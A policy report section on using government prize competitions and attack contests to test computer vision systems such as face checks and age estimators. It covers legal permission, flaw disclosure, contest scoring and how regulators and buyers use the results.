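*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 814 competitions that US agencies listed on a government website between 2010 and 2020. The prizes came to about $243 million, or roughly 0.02% of federal research spending over the period. Only 71 competitions concerned AI, with $21 million in prizes. Prizes averaged about $300,000 per competition, both for AI competitions and overall. These figures leave out staff, venues and computing, which can cost a lot.

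Crawford and Wulkan advise agencies to match the prize to the effort they expect, offer good entrants a quick route to a government contract, and use professional networks to find entrants. Their main example is the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had machines find and repair software flaws. DARPA gave each of seven finalists $750,000 to build a system and offered a top prize of $2 million. The winning team later received defence contracts worth $8 million and $45 million. In a much smaller competition, the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, spent $20,000 on prizes for software that reviews licence agreements and got three products it could license.

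This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. It is based on a few successes, mostly as the agencies themselves described them. Crawford and Wulkan don't compare competitions with grants or contracts for similar work.

Another claimed advantage is that an agency usually pays only for success. DARPA kept its $1 million when no vehicle finished the course in its first race for self-driving cars. Paying only for success works less well when the aim is to find faults. If nobody breaks a face matcher, the agency keeps the prize money but can't tell whether the system is strong or the best attackers stayed away. If the agency paid finalists for their time, as DARPA did in 2016, a contest with no successful attacks would be more informative. The agency could also pay for well-documented attempts that failed.

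Crawford and Wulkan suggest designing the rules so that the contest also counts as the evaluation stage of a federal purchase, which would let the agency buy a winning product without starting the purchasing process again. An attack contest may not produce anything to buy, but the agency could hire the winning team to test the repaired system a few months later.

### Whose system, and whose permission?

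An agency can obtain a vision system in three ways, which differ in whose consent the agency needs and how closely the test matches real use.

| Route | Who has to agree | What entrants attack | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors submit software | Each vendor | A copy prepared for the test | Vendors with weak products may stay away |
| The agency buys the product | Often nobody, if the buyer owns all of it | The product as sold | Much software comes with a restrictive licence or runs on the vendor's servers |
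| The public attacks a live service | The operator, the vendor and any hosting company | The deployed system | Attacks can harm real customers |

Buying the products to test works well for phones and cars. Which? and Dongchedi tested products on sale, so a manufacturer could not keep a weak one out by declining to enter. A bank's face check is harder to buy, because vendors sell such software to businesses under contract and can refuse a customer who plans to publish the results. Even a willing vendor may sell only access to its own servers, which doesn't necessarily include permission to attack them.

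Live testing is the most realistic option and the riskiest. An entrant who fools a bank's selfie check may see a stranger's account, and thousands of failed attempts could lock out real customers or corrupt the bank's fraud records.

#### What the law forbids

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, or damaging one by knowingly sending it code or data. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system.

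It isn't clear how computer misuse law applies to attacks on vision systems. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that many attacks on AI don't require breaking into anything first. Someone who holds a printed photo up to their own banking app is using the app much as any customer would. But if the photo opens another customer's account, the tester has probably gained access without authorisation. A flood of altered images that disrupts the service might also count as damage.

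Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, automated queries and false identities, and some forbid customers to publish test results. Breaking these terms isn't usually a crime in itself, but the company can close the tester's account or sue. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

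#### What a safe harbour can do

A safe harbour is a system owner's promise not to sue or report people who test the system within stated rules. Many companies already make this promise through vulnerability disclosure programmes, which authorise outsiders to look for flaws and tell them where to report what they find. For a contest on a bank's selfie check, the rules might restrict entrants to volunteers' test accounts, cap the number of attempts, and require anyone who sees a real customer's data to stop.

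The promise binds only the party that makes it, so if a bank uses another company's face matcher on a third company's servers, the agency needs permission from all three. Under the prize statute, entrants waive their claims against the government, but vendors keep their claims against entrants. The government also takes no responsibility under the U.S. Code for whether entrants obey federal law.

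Musser and colleagues report the advice of a July 2022 workshop of security staff, academics, lawyers and officials. Participants saw no need to amend anti-hacking law for AI, because malicious attacks are probably illegal already under other laws and a new offence could easily criminalise legitimate research. They wanted agencies to explain how existing security rules apply to AI, and governments to provide test beds, such as NIST's face recognition test, as well as written standards. They also suggested that governments pick a few high-risk uses and build tools that let vendors check their own models.

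A test bed is sensible, but it mostly helps vendors who want to take part. The workshop also took place more than four years ago, so an agency should get current legal advice before it invites anyone to attack a live service.

Crawford and Wulkan suggest a useful compromise in which entrants attack a copy of an AI system that the government uses. They compare it to a 2020 Air Force contest whose finalists tried to hack a satellite in orbit. Attacking a copy puts no real users at risk, and because the government already operates the original, it can check that the copy has the same version and settings. The government would still need the vendor's agreement if the licence restricts testing, but negotiating with one vendor is much easier than persuading a whole market of them.

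### After someone finds a flaw

The standard way to handle a new software security flaw is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, waits (commonly 90 days) while the vendor prepares a fix, and then publishes.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest from 2023 to 2025 for programs that find and repair software flaws, followed this routine. In the final, the seven teams' programs found 25 previously unknown flaws in real open-source projects, as well as many that the organisers had planted. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that coordinators contacted each project's maintainers and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

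#### Why a model is harder to repair

A programmer can usually fix a software bug by changing particular lines of code, check that the fault has gone and send the same update to every user. When a face matcher accepts a morph, there may be no faulty line to change, because the weakness comes from the training data and how the model learned from it. The vendor may have to retrain the model, which can be expensive, make it worse on ordinary pictures and introduce new weaknesses. Some flaws may have no complete fix.

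Vendors may also run many versions of one model, adjusted for different customers or updated continually with new data. An attack or repair that works on one version may fail on another. It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a flaw. Musser and colleagues give the example of sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether or not the wearer intends to deceive anyone. A host can avoid some arguments by stating in the rules what counts as a flaw, for instance an attack that succeeds in at least 5 of 100 attempts.

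A vendor can often reduce the harm before it can remove the flaw. For instance, a bank could lower its app's threshold the same afternoon, although it would then refuse more genuine customers. Limiting attempts or adding a second check might be less disruptive. None of these measures repairs the model, and the bank may need them for much longer than 90 days.

#### Should hosts wait longer, or not at all?

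Participants in the 2022 workshop reached no consensus on whether flaws without a fix call for more secrecy. One thought they do, because publication helps attackers while the vendor can do little. Another argued that a period of secrecy is useful mainly because it gives the vendor time to write a fix. If no fix is coming, this participant said, customers should hear about the weakness soon so they can protect themselves.

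Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different information. A bank needs to know what kind of attack its face check misses and what would reduce the risk, but not how to carry out the attack. A host could therefore warn the vendor and its main customers immediately, in confidence. The 90 days could then serve as a deadline for protective measures and a retest, after which the host could publish the kind of attack and the error rates. It would keep the working examples secret until they stopped working. By contrast, NIST left most attacks unnamed in its 2023 spoof test, and Homeland Security gave vendors aliases.

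Under this plan, early notice could leak, and a vendor with a serious flaw may fairly object that publication after 90 days punishes it for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. The host could extend the deadline when a vendor shows real progress, but it should write the conditions into the rules beforehand, because a vendor that has seen a bad result has a strong incentive to ask for more time.

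The host also has to decide how many of the successful attacks to give the vendor. The vendor may need some of them to reproduce the problem, but if it receives them all, it can tune the model to those exact pictures. Sharing perhaps a third of the examples and retesting with the rest would reduce this risk, and adding newly made attacks of the same kind to the retest would reduce it further.

### Scoring lessons from the AI Cyber Challenge

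In the AI Cyber Challenge, entrants built programs that had to work without human help. The organisers cut the field from 42 teams to seven after a 2024 semifinal. In the August 2025 final, the programs ran for about 143 hours on modified copies of real open-source software. The scored part contained 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had written themselves so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

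| What a program submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A repair that works and keeps the software usable | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, a program earned full points if it submitted at once and half if it waited until the deadline. The points reflected how much work each result would save a developer, so a repair was worth three times as much as proof that a flaw existed. A program could lose points for linking findings incorrectly, because the mistake would waste the developer's time.

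The organisers also reduced a program's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. The reduction was negligible at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A program could therefore submit a few guesses with little effect on its score, but not a large number. The team Theori lost 16.3 points to these penalties and came third, 8.7 points behind the runner-up. It would have finished second without them.

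#### What the organisers learned

In the semifinal, a program got credit for a repair only if it had also triggered the flaw. This was unfair to programs that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so in the final the organisers tested every repair against the inputs from all the teams. They also held three unscored practice rounds, which exposed faults in the teams' programs and in the organisers' systems.

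Reliability affected the ranking more than the organisers may have wanted. Three teams had severe breakdowns, two of which probably began with a project that filled about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a program using only standard methods could have finished in the top three if it had kept running. Several of them were on the winning team and others worked for the organisers, but the estimate doesn't make either group look good.

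The organisers had collected data mainly for scoring, so they often couldn't tell afterwards whether a program had missed a flaw because it lacked the ability or because it had crashed. DHS had a similar problem when three selfie matchers rejected more than half of genuine pairs. A host can prepare for this by recording the intermediate steps of each run and entering a simple system of its own for comparison.

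#### Adapting the scoring to vision systems

The high reward for repairs would be worth copying. Most attack contests on vision models paid people to break the models and left the repairs to others. A host could award points for a defence and test it against every entrant's attacks, as the AI Cyber Challenge did. It would also need to subtract points for each genuine user the defence rejects. In 2016, DARPA similarly penalised repairs that interrupted the service.

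Automatic checks would not be enough to judge repairs. After the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues ran two general-purpose repair programs on the same flaws. Experts examined the repairs that passed every automatic test and found that 38% of one program's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some hid the symptom and left the cause in place. A retrained face matcher could similarly pass the checks if it had learned to recognise only the contest's masks.

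Proving a flaw is also less clear-cut for vision systems. Many software flaws cause a crash every time someone runs the right input, but a printed photo may fool a camera once and then fail nine times. The software contest had a mild version of this problem because one flaw appeared only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, while programs that checked only once discarded valid findings. A vision contest would need to repeat every test, preferably with different phones and lighting.

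Rewarding speed makes less sense in a vision contest than in a software contest, where developers want to hear about flaws quickly. It could encourage every team to submit the easiest printed photo as soon as the contest opens. The host would probably learn more by offering a bonus for kinds of attack that no other team had found.

### The hackathon in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an "AI hackathon initiative" in which academics would test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security would coordinate it with the National Science Foundation, academic partners and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST.

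The plan includes little else on the subject. It sets no date, budget or prize, and it doesn't specify which systems entrants would test, who would give permission or what the agencies would publish. Computer vision would fit under "AI systems", but the surrounding passage is mostly about large language models and their use in national security, so vision may not have been a priority.

As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have held the hackathon. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, describes several steps agencies had taken under the plan but doesn't mention the hackathon. It does cover a Presidential AI Challenge, but that is a showcase for students and teachers. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* still found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations.

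A neighbouring recommendation, for a research programme on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems, has moved further. It became AI Forge, which DARPA introduced in June (*AI Forge*, 2026). DARPA's guide for university teams, also titled *AI Forge*, invites research proposals on problems such as hidden backdoors and better measures of robustness, but does not include a hackathon. This is only indirect evidence, and a small hackathon on one campus could have escaped notice.

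Inviting only academics would leave out commercial testers and independent security researchers, who may know more than academics about how criminals fool a selfie check. Offering cash under the prize statute would exclude many foreign graduate students at American universities, because individual winners must be citizens or permanent residents. A university could enter as an organisation, or the agencies could offer research funding instead.

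Competitors would need a system to test. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, uses face matching at airports every day, so it could give them a copy of that system with volunteers' photos in place of travellers'.

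## What regulators and public buyers can do with the results

When a competition ends, the host has a set of error rates and often the names of some weak products. An agency can use the rates to set a maximum error rate, refuse to buy products that exceed it, or use the results as evidence against a company for false advertising. Ministers can cite the results in support of a law. The results seldom settle a decision alone, and in most known cases the agency would probably have acted much the same way without them, but with weaker evidence.

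### The limits in the US identity guidelines

The main American limits for remote identity checks are in NIST's Special Publication 800-63, which federal agencies follow. NIST released the fourth revision in July 2025. Two of its volumes are both titled *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). One covers people who open an account, and the other covers people who log in to an existing one. Some limits are compulsory and others are only recommended.

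| Measure | Opening an account | Logging in |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors wrongly matched | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000, in every demographic group |
| Genuine users not matched | At most 1 in 100 | Under 5% (recommended) |
| Spoof attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Under 7% | Under 7% (recommended) |
| Database searches that wrongly find a match | At most 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| Forged documents accepted | At most 10% | No limit |
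| Genuine documents rejected | At most 10% | No limit |

IAPAR, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks in which the whole system accepts the attacker as the person they are imitating. To succeed, an attack has to get past both the spoof detector and the face matcher. APCER, which most competitions report, covers only the spoof detector. A product with an APCER of 5% should therefore meet the 7% limit for the same attacks, while one with an APCER of 10% might still meet it if its matcher rejects enough of the attacks that its spoof detector misses.

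The 10% limits for documents are the closest example of a competition result becoming a rule, since the Department of Homeland Security had recommended that figure after its first round of tests. Even so, choosing 10% required judgement, because the measured error rates did not determine the limit. NIST tightened the false match limit at login from 1 in 1,000, partly because the technology had improved and partly to match industry certification, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.

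The spoof limit was more contentious. NIST's 2024 draft for logins recommended an IAPAR under 15% and did not require spoof detection. Meier, of the spoof detection vendor FaceTec, urged NIST to require it and to set the limit at zero, though no test could show that a product met that limit. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, uses both 15% and 7% in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), for different levels of certification. NIST chose 7% and made spoof detection compulsory for faces.

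Meeting the 7% limit isn't enough to make a face check secure. At login, NIST lets a system with good spoof detection accept ten consecutive failed attempts before it must impose delays. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get in within ten tries about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a photo that fails once will often fail again. NIST also requires a physical device, such as a registered phone, alongside the face. It requires account-opening services to look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered device, which can indicate an injection attack, but sets no limit on how many injection attacks may succeed.

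### Has a product met the limit?

NIST doesn't specify how confident a tester has to be in the results. Biometrics Security iTC, a group of specialists who write security requirements, asked it to add "with adequate confidence level" to the false match limit for logins, but the final text doesn't include the phrase. The omission matters most in small tests. A vendor whose product accepts 1 of 20 test attacks can report a rate of 5% and claim to be under 7%, although the true rate could be as high as 22%.

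The FIDO Alliance uses the rule of three to estimate error rates from limited tests, and a buyer can extend this reasoning to tests where some attacks succeed. The table gives the smallest test that would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below 7%.

| Attacks accepted | Attempts needed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 0% |
| 1 | 66 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 2.3% |
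| 3 | 109 | 2.8% |

The first row uses (1 − 0.07)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which holds from *n* = 42. For the second, the tester adds the chance of exactly one success, *n* × 0.07 × (1 − 0.07)ⁿ⁻¹, and again finds the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 5%. The measured rate has to be well below the limit in every row. If one of the better systems in Homeland Security's 2025 rally accepted 1 attack in 60, as its score suggests, its measured rate of 1.7% would not quite rule out a true rate of 7%.

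If a product accepts 10 attacks out of 100, its measured rate is above the 7% limit, but its true rate could be as low as 5.5%. A buyer can still turn the product down, because the vendor hasn't shown that it meets the limit. A regulator that wants to punish the vendor has to show that the product exceeds the limit, and with 100 attempts it would need at least 12 successful attacks to be 95% confident of that. The agency should decide who carries the burden of proof before anyone sees the results.

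The other limits need larger tests. To support a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. Pairing each of 1,600 volunteers with all the others gives about 1.3 million comparisons, but each face appears in 1,599 of them, so they are far from independent.

For people opening accounts, NIST also says that a system may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for everyone. In its example, a system that fails to match 0.6% of all genuine users may fail to match at most 0.75% of those in any group. In a group of 1,000 people, that is the difference between 6 failures and 7.5, which chance could easily produce. The rule is a reasonable aim, but telling the two rates apart reliably would take roughly 18,000 people from each group, and most tests are too small to enforce it.

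### Choosing between products that pass

A buyer can put these limits in a tender and ask for a certificate. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, published criteria for the new NIST revision in 2026 so that assessors have specific things to check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The British deepfake framework is similarly meant to give public bodies comparable figures when they buy.

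It is hard to find a purchase that a competition result clearly caused. Agencies also weigh price, existing contracts and how well a product fits their other software, and they rarely publish how much each factor counted.

A limit only removes the worst products, and the buyer still has to choose among the rest. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 applications a year, 100 of them attacks. Product A accepts 1% of attacks and refuses 5% of genuine applicants. Product B accepts 6% and refuses 1%. Both are under 7%. The office spends $10 on a manual review each time the software refuses a genuine applicant. (All of these figures are invented.)

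| Loss from each successful attack | Yearly cost of A | Yearly cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | About $55,000 | About $40,000 |
| $20,000 | About $70,000 | About $130,000 |

B is cheaper when losses are small, even though it lets in six times as many attackers, but A is much cheaper when losses are large. A buyer can get the error rates for this calculation from a competition but has to supply the costs. The table also leaves out applicants who give up when the software rejects them, which may be the most serious harm for a benefits office. Passport offices face the same choice when they follow NIST's advice on morph detectors and set the threshold by the number of alarms their staff can investigate.

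### IntelliVision and the cost of a false claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The San Jose company IntelliVision sold face recognition software used in home security systems and smart home panels. From late 2018 it advertised the software as having "zero gender or racial bias". It also promised buyers that, because of its spoof detection, the product "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image".

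The complaint, the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, challenges four main claims. NIST's tests bear on only two of them.

| IntelliVision's claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | By one measure in NIST's tests, its algorithms were outside the top 100 in December 2023 |
| No gender or racial bias | NIST's results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth, and the company had no testing to support the claim |
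| Trained on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of them |
| A photo or video cannot fool it | Its own testing was not sufficient to support so absolute a claim |

The measure in the first row was the false non-match rate, the share of genuine users that the software fails to match. The evidence against IntelliVision came from algorithms that the company itself had sent to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. A place outside the top 100 is strong evidence against a claim to be among the best, but it doesn't prove that the software is bad, since the leading entries can be very close together.

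The FTC objected that IntelliVision had made an unqualified promise without enough evidence and had not checked whether its spoof detection worked equally well across demographic groups. The FTC did not cite a NIST spoof test or allege that anyone had fooled the product with a photo. No finite test could have supported the promise that the product "cannot be fooled", but a vendor whose software caught every photo in a test could honestly advertise that result.

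The FTC's commissioners voted unanimously to issue a complaint against IntelliVision and accept a settlement, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The FTC announced the proposed terms in December 2024. The final order, dated 8 January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about its software's effectiveness, accuracy or lack of bias unless it has competent testing to support them, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*. The order settled the FTC's allegations without a court ruling or a fine.

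NIST's results made the accuracy count much easier to support, but the FTC probably would have brought a case without them. It could have relied on the training data and the spoofing claim alone. The approach should work against any vendor that advertises a better competition result than it got, but not against one that has a weak product and makes no claims about it.

### Australia's trial and the minimum age for social media

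Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 that requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Comms Room's *Government trial confirms age assurance tech can protect young Australians online*. The government also paid for a large trial of age checks. The trial's final report is dated August 2025, nine months after the vote, so the trial can't have caused the law, though it could still affect how the regulator applied it.

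The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that audits and certifies age checks, ran the trial. It assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some check identity documents, some infer age from existing records, and others use computer vision to estimate it from a face. Between 1,250 and 1,300 people took part in field tests at 11 schools and other sites in five states and territories.

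#### How hard did the testers try to get round the checks?

The methods volume of the Age Assurance Technology Trial describes 350 to 400 test cases with "mystery shoppers", some of whom used disguises or changed the lighting. Testers also uploaded still photos in place of live selfies, covered parts of their faces and submitted blurred or altered pictures. They checked spoof detection only where the vendor had switched it on, and full penetration testing was outside the trial's scope.

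These are sensible things to try, because a 14-year-old is more likely to borrow a photo than to write software that injects video. But some of the shoppers were adults pretending to be under age, and the law is meant to prevent the reverse. The results are also weak evidence of how the systems would perform against a determined attacker. One vendor, Rigr AI, had no defences against spoofing or injection in its basic product, so any platform using it would have to add its own.

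#### Error rates near the limit

Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) gives combined results for six face estimation vendors at a limit of 16.

| True age | Tests | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |
| 19 | 2,084 | 94% |
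| 20 | 1,174 | 96% |

At this setting, nearly three quarters of 15-year-olds would get an account, and so would a quarter of children under 13. One in seven 16-year-olds would be turned away. The testers left out two other vendors with consistently poor results, and including them would have made these figures worse.

The text beside the table doesn't match it. The text gives wrongful refusal rates of 8.5% for 16-year-olds and 2.6% for 17-year-olds, but the table gives 13.9% and 8.7%. The text also gives acceptance rates consistently above 95% from age 19, but the table gives 93.7% at that age.

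To allow for these errors, the testers suggest a buffer of two to three years. A platform would accept only people whose estimated age is well above 16 and send borderline cases to a second check, such as an identity document. The testers call it a misunderstanding to expect face estimation to enforce an exact age without a buffer.

A buffer is necessary, but three years may not be enough. If the estimates for each age followed a bell curve with the spread in the trial's table, a cut-off of 19 would still accept about a third of 15-year-olds and send about half of 16-year-olds to the second check. This is a rough calculation that pools good and bad vendors, and the best product would do better. But a platform that uses an average product would rely heavily on its second check.

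#### The critics

Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital rights group, objected most strongly to the headline finding that age checks can work "privately, efficiently and effectively". EFA's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released* calls this aspirational and points to significant gaps and margins of error. EFA's chair, John Pane, had resigned from the trial's advisory board that August over the preliminary findings and the press release about them. Senator David Shoebridge was another critic, according to Biometric Update's *Takeaways from the final report on Australia’s Age Assurance Technology Trial*.

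The face estimation results support much of EFA's criticism. Another headline finding was that the trial had independently validated vendors' claims. But the entry for one vendor, IDMission, describes an average error of under one year, while the summary of its test results on the same page shows an error above 4.5 years and many under-age users getting through.

The publication terms were also generous to vendors, who had to agree with the testers' account of their product before it was released. The company that ran the trial had commercial ties to some of the vendors, and five of the six in one of its tables list audits or certificates from it. This doesn't show that the measurements were biased, and the unflattering figures were published, but it may help explain why the headlines were much more positive than the tables.

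Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) describes the trial as a snapshot that considers whether the technologies work as a whole. It was not meant to check every product's claims, rank vendors or establish legal compliance. Ministers who cite it as proof that platforms can enforce the law are claiming more than the trial was designed to show.

#### What the regulator did with it

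The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Progress update* says that Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, commented on the findings before publication, along with the privacy regulator and the department that paid for the work. The Australian Government describes the trial as one part of a broad range of evidence for eSafety's guidance to platforms.

That guidance, published in September 2025, tells platforms that asking users to state their age is not enough and encourages them to combine several methods, but it doesn't name an approved product or set a maximum error rate. The trial supports this advice, since no single method worked well for everyone. But the regulator could have reached the same position from earlier research, so the trial seems to have informed the guidance but not determined its content.

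Without a numeric limit, a platform can't know in advance whether a check that accepts 20% of 15-year-olds would count as a reasonable step. A limit would have been easier to enforce, but it might have favoured the few vendors able to meet it or pushed platforms towards demanding identity documents from everyone.

### What it takes to recall a car

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, needs much less evidence to open an investigation than to order a recall. It can open one based on drivers' complaints, crash reports, a manufacturer's data or a petition from any member of the public. In August 2021 it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with the agency's analysis.

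To order a recall, NHTSA has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The manufacturer can respond before the final decision and then challenge the order in court. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, which means more than a trivial number but not necessarily a large one. Failures caused by foreseeable misuse can count. Orders are rare because manufacturers usually agree to a recall before one is issued.

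NHTSA can act before anyone is hurt. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs, though the company knew of no resulting crashes. The best precedent for an attack contest is from July 2015, when two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. The demonstration caused the recall, or at least its timing. But the company called the recall voluntary, so no court had to decide whether a demonstration alone proves a defect.

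A staged failure can count as evidence of a defect, but its weight depends on how closely the test resembles ordinary driving. If a car on sale in the United States hit a dummy once on a closed road, as cars did in Dongchedi's highway tests, NHTSA would have reason to ask the manufacturer for data but a weak case for ordering a recall. The manufacturer could argue that the hazard was unrealistic, that the result was a one-off or that an attentive driver would have braked. The 2023 Tesla recall weakened the last argument, because it concerned controls that might not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

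A host that wants its results to be useful to NHTSA should reproduce each failure on several cars running the current production software. It should also run the same test on competing models and keep the vehicle logs, which may show whether the camera missed the obstacle or the brakes responded too late. For a deliberate attack, it should record how much skill, equipment and access the attacker needed. Even if it works every time, a sticker that fools one model at one junction is a much smaller risk to the public than the Jeep attack, which worked at a distance on a large fleet.

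### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against tampered training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail, which the Act calls adversarial examples.

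The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that year. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as identifying people at a distance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. No regulator has yet been able to use a competition result to enforce it.

Many of the systems in these competitions will fall outside the duty even then. The list of high-risk biometric uses leaves out software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so a bank's selfie check would normally be exempt. The border control entry excludes the verification of travel documents, which probably covers a good deal of morph detection. Cars have their own approval rules, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, although the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when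 it updates those rules.

Where Article 15 does apply, its weakness is that it doesn't put a number on "appropriate". The Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and this is where competitions could matter most. If ten vendors of a face search system entered a public test and eight missed fewer than 5% of attacks, a provider that missed 40% would struggle to justify its level as appropriate. A single result would not prove a breach, because the provider might have other safeguards around the model, but it would give the authority a good reason to demand the technical file and run its own tests.

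### The version tested and the version sold

All of these uses depend on the tested product resembling the deployed one. A vendor can submit a newer version than the one it sells, a slower and more thorough version, or the same software with a stricter threshold. The tested and deployed products can also differ without any intent to mislead, for instance when a bank's app crops the selfie differently or the bank leaves spoof detection off.

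Services that follow NIST's account-opening rules must assess their biometric software in conditions substantially similar to real use, including the devices their customers are likely to have. They must also use one fixed threshold for everyone. But NIST leaves much of the checking to the service itself, which may not know that a supplier has changed something.

A buyer can use the contract to further reduce the gap between the tested system and the one in use. The host would compute a digital fingerprint of the tested software, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and record it with the threshold and other settings. The vendor would then have to deliver software with the same fingerprint or explain the difference. This works if the software runs on the buyer's own machines. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer can't inspect the file and must rely on unannounced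 tests through volunteers' accounts. These tests can be small. If 42 independent attempts with one kind of attack all fail, the buyer has reasonable evidence that this kind of attack succeeds less than 7% of the time against the live system.

Vendors update software often, sometimes to stop a new attack. A contract that froze the tested version would leave customers exposed, so contracts should allow urgent changes and require a short retest within, say, 30 days.

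### Tuning, age and refusal

Vendors also tune products to the test. As with morph detectors, the host can counter this by adding new attacks after vendors submit their software and publishing the results for old and new attacks separately. A product that misses 2% of the old attacks and 20% of the new ones was probably tuned to the old ones, though the new ones may be harder. Running several products on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

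A pass can also go out of date. NIST requires independent tests "periodically" without giving an interval, so a service could rely on a three-year-old result and argue that it complies. Buyers could treat a result as valid for 12 months or until the vendor makes a major change, whichever comes first. Yearly tests are expensive for small vendors, but a host could cut the cost by repeating only the attacks that came closest to succeeding and adding a few new ones.

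The hardest problem is that a vendor with a weak product can avoid a bad score by refusing to take part. NIST's rules discourage this among companies that want federal identity work by requiring a service to publish the results of its biometric and document tests. But the service may publish its biometric results in summary form, which could hide the attack that succeeded most often. If the service uses software to detect forged images, a client agency can ask which fakes the software was tested on and how many it missed.

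Other public buyers could require products to have a recent independent test result. If a particular competition can't test a product, such as a spoof detector that needs an infrared camera, they could accept an equivalent test from an accredited laboratory. A regulator may need legal power to demand access to software that a vendor sells only under contract, since vendors can decline to enter a voluntary competition.
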